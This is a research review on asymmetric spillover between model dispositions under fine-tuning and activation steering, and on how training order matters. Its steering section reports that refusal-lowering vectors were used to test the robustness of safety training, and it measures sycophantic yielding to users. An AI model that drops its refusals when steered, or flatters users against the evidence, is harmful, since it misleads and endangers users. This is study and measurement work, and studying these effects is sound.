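When an asymmetry comes from a general difference, a developer will still see B rise after training on A, but has no reason to single out A, because other training would have raised B too. Such differences seem common among tasks and languages. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models on one task in one language at a time, with three seeds, and tested each on every other combination of four tasks and eleven languages. The choice of test explained 41% of the variation in the results, compared with 10% for the choice of training data. For example, scores on a general knowledge task improved after training on any of the other three tasks, but training on general knowledge barely improved scores on the others.

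### Unequal training

The same study shows that training strength can easily differ between two directions. Training on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, helped other tasks most, but its training signal covered the full text of each example, while the signal for the other tasks covered only the answer. Dymkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of TruthfulQA's apparent influence.

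Dividing spillover by the on-target effect is a partial remedy, and it can make the comparison worse when there is drift. Suppose two runs each raise a third trait by 0.3 through drift alone, but one raises its target trait by 2.0 and the other by 0.3. The ratios are 0.15 and 1.0, so the weaker run appears to have far more influence. An experimenter therefore has to subtract drift before dividing.

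Training each trait at several strengths and comparing slopes, as Mukherjee and colleagues did for topics, is safer. Their results show which settings must match between runs. Changing the weight decay or the rank of the LoRA matrices moved the slopes for unsafe advice by at most 0.13 in one Qwen model. Changing which layers they trained mattered more. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice across models was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. An asymmetry between traits could therefore be an artefact if the two runs changed different parts of the network.

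### Random variation between runs

Two runs on the same data can differ because of the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. Hunter and colleagues used one seed per run, as did *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covered 104 combinations of model and dataset.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) shows that the direction of a difference can change with the seed. It compared training on insecure and secure code in 12 open models, using two seeds for all but one model. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the insecure version scored 0.33 lower on alignment than the secure version with one seed and 0.37 higher with the other. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly misaligned with both seeds.

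Changing the random seed often changes the size of an effect without removing it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made models more harmful with every seed, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness scores of five otherwise identical runs ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. This variation is more of a concern for an asymmetry, because an asymmetry is a difference between two effect sizes.

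More runs make it easier to tell a real difference from noise, but halving the size of the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimated that detecting a 6.3-point difference in task accuracy would take about 11 seeds per condition, and a 3.2-point difference about 40.

Noise also lowers the correlation between mirrored cells. Hunter and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18, but the agreement of 0.71 between models suggests that noise does not fully explain why it is so low. Drift complicates this comparison because it raises agreement between models while lowering agreement between mirrored cells.

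A rough calculation allows for both. Drift's correlation with spillover is 0.58, which suggests that drift accounts for about 0.34 (0.58²) of the variation. Subtracting this from 0.71 leaves 0.37, the mirrored correlation that symmetric links would produce. The observed correlation is 0.18, about half of that, so some asymmetry seems to remain. Uneven training strength or quirks in the shared sample answers may still explain it.

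### The ends and units of the scale

A trait that starts near the top of its scale can hardly rise, so any positive effects in its column of the spillover matrix will look small, even if the true effects are large. In the simulations in *Robustness of statistical methods*, as more scores piled up at the end of a scale, the measured difference shrank towards zero and its confidence interval narrowed, so the problem can look like precise evidence of no effect.

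The choice of units also matters away from the ends of the scale. Suppose that training on A raises B from 50% to 60%, and training on B raises A from 5% to 10%. In percentage points, A has twice as much influence as B. In log-odds, the changes are 0.41 and 0.75, so B has more influence. Hunter and colleagues divide by each trait's standard deviation, which puts traits in similar units, but the standard deviation depends on the questions. A set of very similar questions tends to have a small standard deviation, which inflates every effect on that trait.

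Opposite signs are stronger evidence, because no order-preserving change of units can turn a rise into a fall. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* makes the general point that a change of scale can remove a statistical interaction only if the lines on its graph do not cross. Drift can still change a sign, as the sentience example shows, so the correction for drift has to come first.

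### The best statistical test so far

In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) dealt with most of these problems, although they studied types of task rather than dispositions. They had GPT-5-mini turn 110 research papers on motor control into eight types of exercise, including definitions, causal explanations, critiques of methods and "multi-hop" questions that need two pieces of evidence. Because all the exercises came from the same papers, the types differed mainly in what the model had to do. The study took 751 fine-tuning runs.

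In the main experiment, each run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among one to six types. Siboni and Rostami then tested the model on types that it had not trained on. For each tested type T, they fitted an additive regression:

accuracy on T = μ_T + Σ β(S→T) · z_S + error

The sum runs over the other seven types, and z_S is 1 if the mixture included type S and 0 otherwise. Each entry in the "transfer map" is one of the seven coefficients minus their average, which gives the change in accuracy on T, in percentage points, when S replaces an average source. This removes the kind of drift described above, because μ_T or the average absorbs any change in accuracy on T that is common to all training.

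They compared the map with its transpose, which swaps the trained and tested types, and then tested each of the 28 pairs:

| Model and source texts | Correlation of map with transpose | Pairs whose two effects differ | Pairs with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, motor control | 0.30 | 14 of 28 | 3 |
| Mistral-24B, motor control | 0.29 | 13 of 28 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, cancer abstracts | 0.26 | 9 of 28 | 0 |

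A pair counts as different if the 95% interval for the difference between its two effects excludes zero. It counts as having opposite signs only if the interval for each effect also excludes zero. If every pair were symmetric, one or two of the 28 would still count as different by chance. The cancer test had only a tenth as many questions, which may be why fewer of its pairs passed.

The clearest example of a real asymmetry is between definitions and multi-hop questions. In Qwen3-32B, replacing an average source with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.27 points (95% interval 3.55 to 6.84). Replacing an average source with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.24 points (0.75 to 1.68). The coefficient for this second effect was already negative (−1.92) before the average was subtracted, so the subtraction alone doesn't explain the drop.

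Siboni and Rostami tested whether the map departs from perfect symmetry. Their null hypothesis for each pair was β(A→B) = β(B→A), and they found the intervals by bootstrap, refitting the regression on random resamples of the mixtures. The low overall correlation of 0.30 would not have been enough to show asymmetry, because noise in the estimates also lowers it. A common method is to shuffle the entries of the map many times and check whether the real correlation is unusual. Shuffling makes the two directions unrelated, so that method tests whether the map is more symmetric than random numbers.

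Unequal units don't explain the result either. Rescaling the published Qwen3-32B motor-control map so that every tested type has the same spread leaves its correlation with its transpose at about 0.27. The result also isn't mainly due to some types being better sources in general. By the chain logic above, general differences between types account for about a fifth of the squared gaps in that map, or about a third after the rescaling. One of the four opposite-sign pairs in Mistral-24B is doubtful because its effects are only −0.32 and +0.20 and it involves a matching task on which models scored close to the maximum.

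The map also predicted the results of new runs better than a forecast of no change. Siboni and Rostami recorded its predictions for eight changes of mixture before training, and the average error was 2.31 points, compared with 6.20 for the no-change forecast. However, the number of examples was fixed, so each added type displaced others, and the map therefore measures the effect of substitution. The types also drew on partly different passages, so some of the asymmetry may come from content.

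### A convincing test for dispositions

Nobody has yet applied this standard to dispositions. An experiment that did could combine the methods above:

1. Choose eight traits that start near the middle of their scales, which gives 28 pairs.
2. For each trait, have the same model write five separate sets of training answers with similar length and format. Use a different set and seed for each repeat, so that the quirks of one set do not recur in every run.
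3. Train each trait both upwards and downwards. If drift is the same in both cases, half the difference between the two effects on B is [(d_B + p) − (d_B − p)] / 2 = p, and the drift cancels. Hunter and colleagues already have downward runs for seven traits, enough for up to 21 pairs.
4. Train neutral controls on answers by the same model, to check how large the drift is and whether it is stable.
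5. Train at three strengths, always on the same layers, and compare the slopes of off-target against on-target change.
6. Test each pair against the hypothesis of equal slopes, resampling over both answer sets and seeds, and correct for the 28 comparisons. Repeat the analysis in different units and in a second family of models.

Testing eight traits in one model, with two directions of training, three strengths and five repeats, would take 240 runs plus the neutral controls, about a third of the number Siboni and Rostami needed. The most convincing result would be a pair of traits whose effects on each other have opposite signs in both families, because neither stable drift nor a choice of units could produce it.

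## Does steering a model's activations show the same one-way effects?

In some pairs of traits, steering one shifts the other more than the reverse, but the largest gaps so far come from pairs whose vectors moved their own traits by very different amounts. In the best-measured pair, sycophancy and willingness to update on evidence, which trait affects the other more depends on the model and the questions.

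### How a steering vector works

To build a vector for sycophancy, an experimenter collects pairs of answers to the same requests, one sycophantic and one independent, and runs them through the model. The vector d is the average activation at a chosen layer for the sycophantic answers (μ⁺) minus the average for the independent ones (μ⁻):

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Steering adds a multiple of d, scaled to length one, to the activations h:

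h′ = h + α · d / ‖d‖

A positive α should raise sycophancy and a negative α should lower it. If another trait changes too, the vector must be responsible, because the weights and the questions stay the same. Steering involves no training, so it causes no forgetting or fine-tuning drift. The experimenter can also adjust α until two vectors change their own traits by the same amount, and can use a random vector of the same length as a control.

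Steering can have one-way effects even though the angle between two vectors is the same in both directions. Suppose warmth depends only on the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation and sycophancy only on the second. Let the warmth vector be (0.8, 0.6) and the sycophancy vector (0, 1). Adding the warmth vector raises warmth by 0.8 and sycophancy by 0.6. Adding the sycophancy vector raises sycophancy by 1 and leaves warmth unchanged. The cosine between the vectors is 0.6 and, like a correlation, can't show the direction of influence.

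### Which traits spread effects and which receive them

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to hallucinate less, to show less social bias, or to refuse less, the last as a test of how robust their safety training is. They used five steering methods and kept the layer and strength that worked best on validation data, after discarding settings that disturbed ordinary answers too much. They then measured "entanglement", the typical change in areas they had not steered:

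E = √[(1/n) Σ (y′ − y)²]

Here y and y′ are the scores on a dataset before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling. These are the averages over models and methods, in percentage points:

| Steered towards | Refusal | Hallucination | Bias | Social behaviours | Reasoning | Epistemic integrity | Normative judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
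| Less refusal | – | 3.2 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Less hallucination | 0.8 | – | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Less bias | 0.7 | 2.2 | – | 3.7 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Social behaviours include sycophancy, claiming human traits and encouraging users to keep chatting. Epistemic integrity covers common misconceptions and subtle changes of meaning when the model rephrases a text. Normative judgment covers short moral dilemmas.

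Lowering refusal affected nearly every other area. Steering against hallucination usually had few side effects, but some were large. For example, it moved political views up to 28 points left in one model and 25 points right in another. Social behaviours and normative judgment changed the most in every row, while reasoning barely changed.

Some of the change in social behaviours may be noise, because each of those tests has only about 110 prompts. If steering flipped one answer in ten at random, the score would typically change by about 3 points, which is close to the 3.7 and 4.2 in the lower two rows. Noise cannot explain the 12.9 in the top row. Siu and colleagues also split the squared changes into harmful and beneficial parts. The harmful part made up 99% of the total in the top row, compared with 67% for bias steering and 62% for hallucination steering.

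The table reports effects in both directions for three pairs of behaviors, and two of the pairs look strongly one-sided. Lowering refusal changed hallucination by 3.2 points and bias by 2.8, while steering against hallucination or bias changed refusal by only 0.8 and 0.7 points, respectively. But these figures are not adjusted for how far each vector moved its own target. In two of the three models, the best methods moved refusal more than half as far as it could go, while bias steering never achieved even 20% of its maximum possible change.

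Adjusting for this can reverse the ranking. Siu and colleagues divide the on-target gain, as a share of the room for improvement, by the total entanglement. With one of the two methods that substantially changed refusal, this ratio in Llama-3.1-8B was 7.91 for refusal, 4.19 for bias and 0.33 for hallucination. Refusal steering therefore had the smallest side effects per unit of gain, and the order was the same in the other two models. The ratios combine all side effects, so they cannot be used to correct individual mirrored cells.

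Effects on refusal were also hard to measure. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, so a vector that strengthened refusal could barely have changed the score. The previous section's check on chains of gaps also suggests general differences between the dispositions. The gaps from refusal to hallucination (2.4) and from hallucination to bias (0.7) add up to 3.1, while the direct gap from refusal to bias is 2.1. Spread over the three pairs, that difference of 1.0 is about 0.3 each, so nearly all of the two large gaps involving refusal could arise because refusal steering has wide effects and refusal scores rarely move.

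The fairest comparison is between hallucination and bias, where the effects were close in size (2.9 and 2.2). But steering against hallucination mostly made bias worse (83% of the squared change was harmful), while steering against bias helped and harmed hallucination scores about equally (52% harmful).

Bias and morality seem to conflict in both directions. Steering against bias mostly lowered scores on the moral dilemmas. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, two methods that improved those scores also increased both kinds of bias the benchmark measures.

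### Sycophancy and legitimate updating

A model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on many sycophancy tests. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures two behaviours separately. "Unsupported yielding" is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when a user merely suggests a wrong one. "Rational updating" is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when given good evidence.

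They used DPO to train four models either to resist pressure or to accept evidence, and measured both behaviours each time. This gives both mirrored cells. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, were:

| Questions | Resistance training: yielding | Resistance training: updating | Evidence training: updating | Evidence training: yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | +7.8 | +20.7 |
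| Little-known facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.5 | −26.4 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −12.5 | +4.2 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +15.0 | +11.7 |

On TruthfulQA, the influence ran almost entirely from updating to yielding. On algebra it was nearly symmetric, since each point of on-target change came with roughly 0.7 points of unwanted change in one direction and 0.8 in the other. On PopQA, each kind of training improved both behaviours. The fact-checking row is harder to interpret because evidence training raised updating when the user presented the evidence as a personal opinion, but not when the same evidence came as a reference note.

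Across all four models, resistance training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases and damaged updating in 9 of those 12. Evidence training raised updating in 13 cases and increased yielding in 7. Resistance training seems to affect updating more than evidence training affects yielding, but the comparison is uneven because Ma and colleagues measured updating in two ways and counted damage to either, while they measured yielding in only one way.

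They also steered the models on TruthfulQA, which allows a rare comparison between steering and training on the same pair of behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector against yielding, added at one layer, lowered yielding by 5.7 points and left updating unchanged. A vector for updating raised updating by 3.0 points and yielding by 3.8. Training showed the same one-way pattern, and SFT on the preferred answers gave a similar result.

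The steering evidence is very thin. When Ma and colleagues applied the updating vector to selected attention heads instead of a whole layer, yielding fell by 5.7 points. But the test has so few questions that a 5.7-point change is three answers and a 3.8-point change is two. The training pattern isn't general either, because evidence training on TruthfulQA lowered yielding by 4.8 points in Gemma-3-4B.

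To explain why the behaviours move together, Ma and colleagues looked for the neurons that most affected the model's choice between the right and wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons for yielding were also in the top 50 for updating, depending on the model. Chance would produce almost no overlap. The average cosine between the two steering vectors ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets.

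Some of this similarity may come from the method. The baseline for both behaviours was a conversation with no second user message, so the effects of receiving any follow-up at all would appear in both sets of neurons and both vectors. A neutral follow-up would have been a better baseline.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they zeroed out 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers but mattered little for ordinary ones. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and with new kinds of pressure, while general performance changed little. The models also became less willing to accept claims from experts, reference works and tools, even when those claims would have corrected a mistake.

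For the reverse direction, Shapira and colleagues compared the selected weights. They repeated the selection using only examples of updating on reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with different random seeds gave 70–85% overlap, so the two behaviours share some weights but far from all of them. Overlap is symmetric, like a cosine, so it can't show which behaviour depends more on the other.

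A model that defers less to users may also accept fewer good corrections, which matters when comparing models on sycophancy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions in these tests were correct. Prompts that told the models not to defer to users made them defer less to both users and credible sources. A developer who trains against sycophancy should therefore also test whether the model still accepts good corrections.

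### Risk-taking that does not transfer

Two behaviours with the same name can have almost no influence on each other. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on two gambling tasks from psychology. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, at the risk of hitting a losing card. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that earns more as it grows but may burst.

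They built vectors from the models' own choices, by contrasting situations in which a model took more risk with situations in which it took less. They tried two versions of this method. The effects below are in log-odds, and each is the difference between steering up and steering down:

| Vector | Effect on its own task | Effect on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Cards, first version | 0.85 | 0.12 |
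| Balloon, first version | 1.63 | 0.03 |
| Cards, second version | 1.77 | 0.09 |
| Balloon, second version | 0.75 | 0.03 |

Neither task's vector had much effect on the other task. Overall, the vectors kept about 7% of their effect when applied to the other task (interval 3–13%). In the first version, the card vector's effect on the balloon task was 14% of its effect on its own task, compared with 2% in the reverse direction. In the second version, the shares were 5% and 4%, so the apparent one-way influence in the first is probably a quirk of one vector.

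The models' answers about risk were just as separate from their behaviour. Vectors from descriptions of risk-takers, or from broad personality profiles, shifted questionnaire answers by more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 tests, but did not clearly shift behaviour on the gambling tasks in any of 40 tests. Vectors from the models' own choices shifted behaviour in all 16 tests and had only weak effects on questionnaire answers. A spillover matrix that relies on questionnaires, like the one from the "dark triad" experiment, may therefore describe models' self-descriptions better than their behaviour.

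### Why steering and training can disagree

A steering vector changes a model's behavior while it is applied, without changing the weights. Training changes the weights, which causes drift and also teaches the model incidental features of the answers, such as their tone. If the answers on both sides of the contrast share a feature, it cancels out of the steering vector. So if a one-way effect appears under SFT but not under steering, drift or these shared features may have caused it.

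Steering has a similar problem, because a strong enough push in any direction disturbs a model. When Kocielnik and colleagues raised the strength of their random vectors from 1 to 8, the disturbance grew five- to ninefold on the questionnaires but only two- to sevenfold on the gambling tasks. At high strengths, a trait measured by questionnaire could therefore look easier to influence because its test is less stable. Random vectors of matching strength can serve as a control, as a neutral fine-tuning run does for training, but *SteeringSafety*'s entanglement scores do not subtract their effect.

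The same vector can have opposite effects depending on whether it is added while a model runs or while it is being fine-tuned. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* added a sycophancy vector to Qwen3.5 models while they ran, which turned 87.7% of the smallest model's independent answers sycophantic. It also added the vector while fine-tuning the models on sycophantic answers, then removed it afterwards. The largest model was then sycophantic 62% less often than a version fine-tuned on the same answers without the vector, probably because the vector already supplied much of the sycophancy during training and left less for the weights to learn. Random vectors sometimes worked as well at higher strengths, so the effect was not always specific to sycophancy.

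Training can also create links that do not show up under steering. Kocielnik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning models on risky choices led them to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Steering with the vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues derived from risky choices barely changed how models described themselves, so a developer who relied on steering alone would have had little warning of that side effect.

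## When does a one-way influence make training order matter?

A one-way influence favours one training order only if the second stage works differently because of the first, or erases part of what the first stage taught. A spillover matrix can't show either effect, because it records only how each kind of training changes the original model. The mathematics of gradient steps shows where one-way influences come from and what determines the effect of order. It deals with losses, the measures of error that training reduces, so it applies to dispositions only indirectly.

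### Why small steps have equal effects

Let L_A and L_B be the training losses for traits A and B. The gradient g_A lists how fast L_A rises as each of the model's weights increases. Plain gradient descent moves the weights θ a short way in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η g_A

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. If the step is small, its effect on the other trait's loss is approximately

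L_B(θ′) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η⟨g_A, g_B⟩

where ⟨g_A, g_B⟩ is the inner product: multiply the matching entries of the two gradients and add the results. A step on B changes L_A by −η⟨g_B, g_A⟩, which is the same number. If a small step towards warmth lowers the sycophancy loss by 0.01, a step towards sycophancy at the same learning rate lowers the warmth loss by 0.01.

Small steps of plain gradient descent therefore produce no one-way influence between losses, so the asymmetries that researchers measure must have another cause.

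### Four sources of asymmetry

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_A = (3, 0) and g_B = (1, 1). The inner product is 3, so a step that trains either trait lowers the other trait's loss by 3η. But a step on A lowers A's loss by 9η, while a step on B lowers B's loss by only 2η. Divided by these on-target gains, A's effect on B is 3/9 ≈ 0.33 and B's effect on A is 3/2 = 1.5.

B looks 4.5 times as influential only because its own loss falls more slowly. The ratio is still the right figure for a developer who trains each trait to a set level, since B will need more steps and so will move A further. For a developer who gives each trait the same number of steps, the raw effects matter, and they are equal. Dividing by a positive number can't change a sign, so it can't explain pairs like definitions and multi-hop questions, whose effects on each other had opposite signs in Siboni and Rostami's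 experiments.

**Scores that differ from the training loss.** Researchers train on a loss but usually report a score, such as a judge's rating. If s_A and s_B are the scores, a step on A changes s_B by −η⟨∇L_A, ∇s_B⟩, and a step on B changes s_A by −η⟨∇L_B, ∇s_A⟩, where ∇ is the gradient. These changes depend on four different gradients, so they need not be equal or even have the same sign. For example, Siboni and Rostami trained on the wording of reference answers, but counted an open answer as correct if its sentence embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning, had a similarity above 0.85 to the reference's embedding.

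The same point may help explain why spillover was more symmetric under GRPO than under SFT in the 24-trait experiment. The SFT loss measures how improbable the sample answers are under the model, which is quite different from a judge's score for new answers. With GRPO, Hunter and colleagues rewarded the judge's score directly, so training roughly followed that score's gradient. Both expressions then reduce to nearly the same inner product, ⟨∇s_A, ∇s_B⟩, but not exactly, because the researchers rescaled each trait's scores before comparing them.

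**Curvature.** Gradients change as the weights move, and over a long run these changes add up. Take a model with a single weight θ and two quadratic losses:

L_A = ½θ²

L_B = 2(θ − 1)²

L_A has curvature 1 and its optimum at 0, while L_B has curvature 4 and its optimum at 1. At a starting point of 0.5, the gradients are 0.5 and −2, so the traits pull in opposite directions. With η = 0.1, training on one trait harms the other as follows:

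| Length of training | Rise in L_B from training on A | Rise in L_A from training on B |
|---|---|---|
| One step, first-order estimate | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| One step, exact | 0.105 | 0.120 |
| Until the trained loss reaches its optimum | 1.500 | 0.375 |

Training on B does slightly more harm than training on A after one step, but after full training, training on A does four times as much harm. A spillover matrix measured after a few updates can therefore show the opposite direction of influence from one measured on fully trained models, even without noise.

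**Adaptive optimizers.** Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) approximates the early part of Adam training by sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Fine-tuning with sign descent performed about as well as with Adam. The kernel that describes how training on one example affects another is symmetric for plain gradient descent but not for sign descent.

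With the gradients above, sign descent on A moves the weights along (1, 0) and lowers L_B by η. Sign descent on B moves them along (1, 1) and lowers L_A by 3η. The effects can also have opposite signs. If g_A = (3, −1) and g_B = (1, 2), a step on A raises L_B by η, while a step on B lowers L_A by 2η. The optimizer alone can therefore produce a pair in which A harms B and B helps A, at the first step.

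### Why the more influential trait may belong last

Suppose that training on either trait adds 2 points to that trait, and that training on A also adds 0.8 points to B. The influence runs entirely from A to B. Whether the order matters depends on what the second stage does to earlier gains:

| Order | Effects simply add up | Second stage halves all earlier gains |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | A 2, B 2.8 | A 1, B 2.4 |
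| B then A | A 2, B 2.8 | A 2, B 1.8 |

If the effects add up, the order makes no difference. With halving, A then B gives a total of 3.4 points and B then A gives 3.8, so the total is higher when A, the influential trait, comes last.

This contradicts the common intuition that foundations should come first. The reason is that training on A produces two gains, one in A and one in B, and both are safe from erasure if A comes last. In general, if each trait gains g from its own training, A adds s to B, and a later stage preserves a share r of earlier gains, the totals are:

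A then B: g + rg + rs

B then A: g + rg + s

Training A last is better by s(1 − r), which here is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The order makes no difference if there is no forgetting (r = 1) or no spillover (s = 0).

The advice is easy to reverse, as these variations on the halving example show:

| Change to the example | A then B | B then A | Order with the higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 1, B 2.4 | A 2, B 1.8 | B then A |
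| Training on B adds 3 points if A came first | A 1, B 3.4 | A 2, B 1.8 | A then B |
| Training on B erases only a tenth of earlier gains | A 1.8, B 2.72 | A 2, B 1.8 | A then B |
| Training on A lowers B by 0.8 instead of raising it | A 1, B 1.6 | A 2, B 0.2 | A then B |

In the row where B's training adds 3 points, A is a true foundation because it both adds to B and makes the later training on B more effective. Measuring S(A→B) can't detect the second effect, because it involves no training on B. The experimenter has to train on B twice, once from the original model and once from the model already trained on A, and compare the gains.

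The last row matters when training has side effects. In the 24-trait experiment, for example, cooperation training raised harmful compliance. If later training erases earlier effects, it makes sense to train cooperation before refusal, so that the refusal stage can undo some of that increase.

The choice also depends on the developer's priorities. In the original halving example, training A last gains 1 point of A and loses 0.6 points of B. A developer who values a point of B more than 1.67 times as much as a point of A should therefore train A first.

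### Theories of task order

Theoretical work on longer sequences of tasks partly supports putting influential training last. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (Li and Hiratani, 2025) derives a formula for the average error of a linear network that learns several tasks in sequence. If the tasks are clearly similar on average, the network should learn them in order from least to most typical, meaning that the tasks that resemble many of the others come last. Consecutive tasks should also be dissimilar. Both rules improved results on three sets of image-classification tasks. But in simulations where the average similarity was positive but small, putting typical tasks last no longer reliably helped.

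For two dispositions, this theory predicts the same average error in either training order. Its similarities are symmetric, so two tasks have just one similarity between them, and swapping the tasks leaves every term in the formula unchanged. Order can affect the predicted average error only with three or more tasks, and the effect then depends on how similar each task is to the rest, not on which of two tasks influences the other more.

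Other theoretical results are also limited to special cases. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) shows that alternating between two categories of task minimizes forgetting when there are four or six tasks in total. It describes the general problem as "highly nontrivial". *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) still lists as an open question whether a good order can reduce forgetting on its own.

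### The Lie bracket

For two small gradient steps, it is possible to work out exactly what makes the order matter. Suppose the model takes a step on A and then a step on B. By the time of the second step, the weights have moved by −ηg_A, so the gradient for B is no longer g_B. It is approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A, where H_B is the Hessian of L_B, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature. The two orders therefore end at:

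θ_AB ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

θ_BA ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

The first-order parts are identical and cancel, which leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The expression in parentheses is the Lie bracket, or commutator, of the two updates. It is zero if neither step changes the other trait's gradient, as when their effects are additive.

The two quadratic losses provide a check. The bracket is 4 × 0.5 − 1 × (−2) = 4, so with η = 0.1 the endpoints should differ by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. Step by step:

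- **A then B.** The step on A moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.45. The gradient for B there is 4 × (0.45 − 1) = −2.2, so the next step moves the weight to 0.67.
- **B then A.** The step on B moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.70. The gradient for A there is 0.70, so the next step moves the weight to 0.63.

The two orders end 0.04 apart, as predicted. The match is exact because a quadratic has constant curvature. Each loss is lower when its own step comes last. Ending with A's step gives 0.63, where the losses are 0.198 for A and 0.274 for B, and ending with B's step gives 0.67, where they are 0.224 and 0.218.

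The bracket depends on curvature, while first-order spillover depends only on gradients. In this example, order matters even though first-order spillover is equal in both directions. If neither loss had curvature, the order of plain gradient steps would never matter, but there could still be a strong one-way influence on scores that differ from the losses. So even a perfectly measured spillover matrix does not contain the bracket, which determines the order effect.

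The factor η² makes the effect of order tiny for a single pair of steps, but the effect grows quickly with more steps. If each stage takes k steps instead of one, the gap is about k² times as large, as long as the gradients and curvatures stay roughly constant. In real fine-tuning they eventually change, and the formula becomes unreliable.

### Predicting the better order

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, turned the bracket into a method for choosing between two orders. It takes two training datasets, A and B, and a target dataset E on which the loss should be low:

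1. Compute the gradients g_A and g_B and the bracket b = H_B g_A − H_A g_B. This doesn't require the full Hessians, because software can compute the product of a Hessian and a vector directly.
2. Compute the target's gradient g_E at θ − η(g_A + g_B), a point very close to where both orders end.
3. Take the inner product ⟨g_E, b⟩. If it is negative, train on A first. If it is positive, train on B first.

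In the quadratic example, with A's own loss as the target, step 2 gives a gradient of 0.65. The predicted difference in loss between the orders is 0.65 × 0.04 = 0.026, which equals the true difference. Using the gradient at the starting point instead would have given a predicted difference of 0.020.

Sweeney tested the method on small language models by training them in both orders and checking which had the lower loss on the target. In the SFT tests, the datasets were categories of instructions, such as summarization. In the DPO tests, they were parts of a collection of preference pairs, and in the plain-text tests they were sources such as Wikipedia and legal documents. Sweeney made each prediction once, before any training. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, where guessing would score 50%:

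| Steps on each dataset | SFT (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | DPO (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | Plain text (Llama-3.2-1B) | Plain text with AdamW (Llama-3.2-1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 93.0 | – |
| 5 | – | – | 94.3 | 47.7 |
| 10 | – | – | 89.4 | 51.3 |
| 20 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 57.1 |
| 50 | – | – | 65.3 | 46.7 |

The one-step results mainly confirm that the algebra works in real language models. On Llama, the bracket was right in 93.6% of cases, compared with 77.5% for a simpler rule of training last on the dataset whose gradient is more similar to the target's, so the curvature terms add information. But accuracy falls with longer training, and fine-tuning runs often take hundreds or thousands of steps. With AdamW, the predictions were close to chance at every training length.

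In the main language-model tests, Sweeney also trained only two weight matrices in the last layer, about 1–2% of the model. When Sweeney trained weights across eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 80.9%, but the method reduced the average excess loss from bad choices by only 22% relative to picking an order at random, compared with 64% in the one-step test on the last layer.

The differences between the two orders were also small. At a learning rate of 0.001, Llama's loss on the target differed by 0.0003 on average between them. Correctly predicting such a small difference may have no practical use.

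The method can order many datasets with little compute. If every comparison uses the target's gradient at the starting point, ranking the datasets takes only one Hessian–vector product per dataset. For 56 subjects from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the resulting order beat at least 99% of 500 random orders, though with only one training step per subject. For sets of three datasets, the method picked the best of the six possible orders in 87.5% of cases.

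Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested the bracket on small image classifiers over longer runs (about 370 to 470 steps per task). Kwapong compared the bracket's length early in training on the second task with how much the first task's loss eventually differed between the two orders. When the network had learned the first task well, with 97–99% accuracy, the rank correlations were between 0.68 and 0.83. In a network that had reached only 78%, they were 0.03 and 0.29 in the two versions of the experiment.

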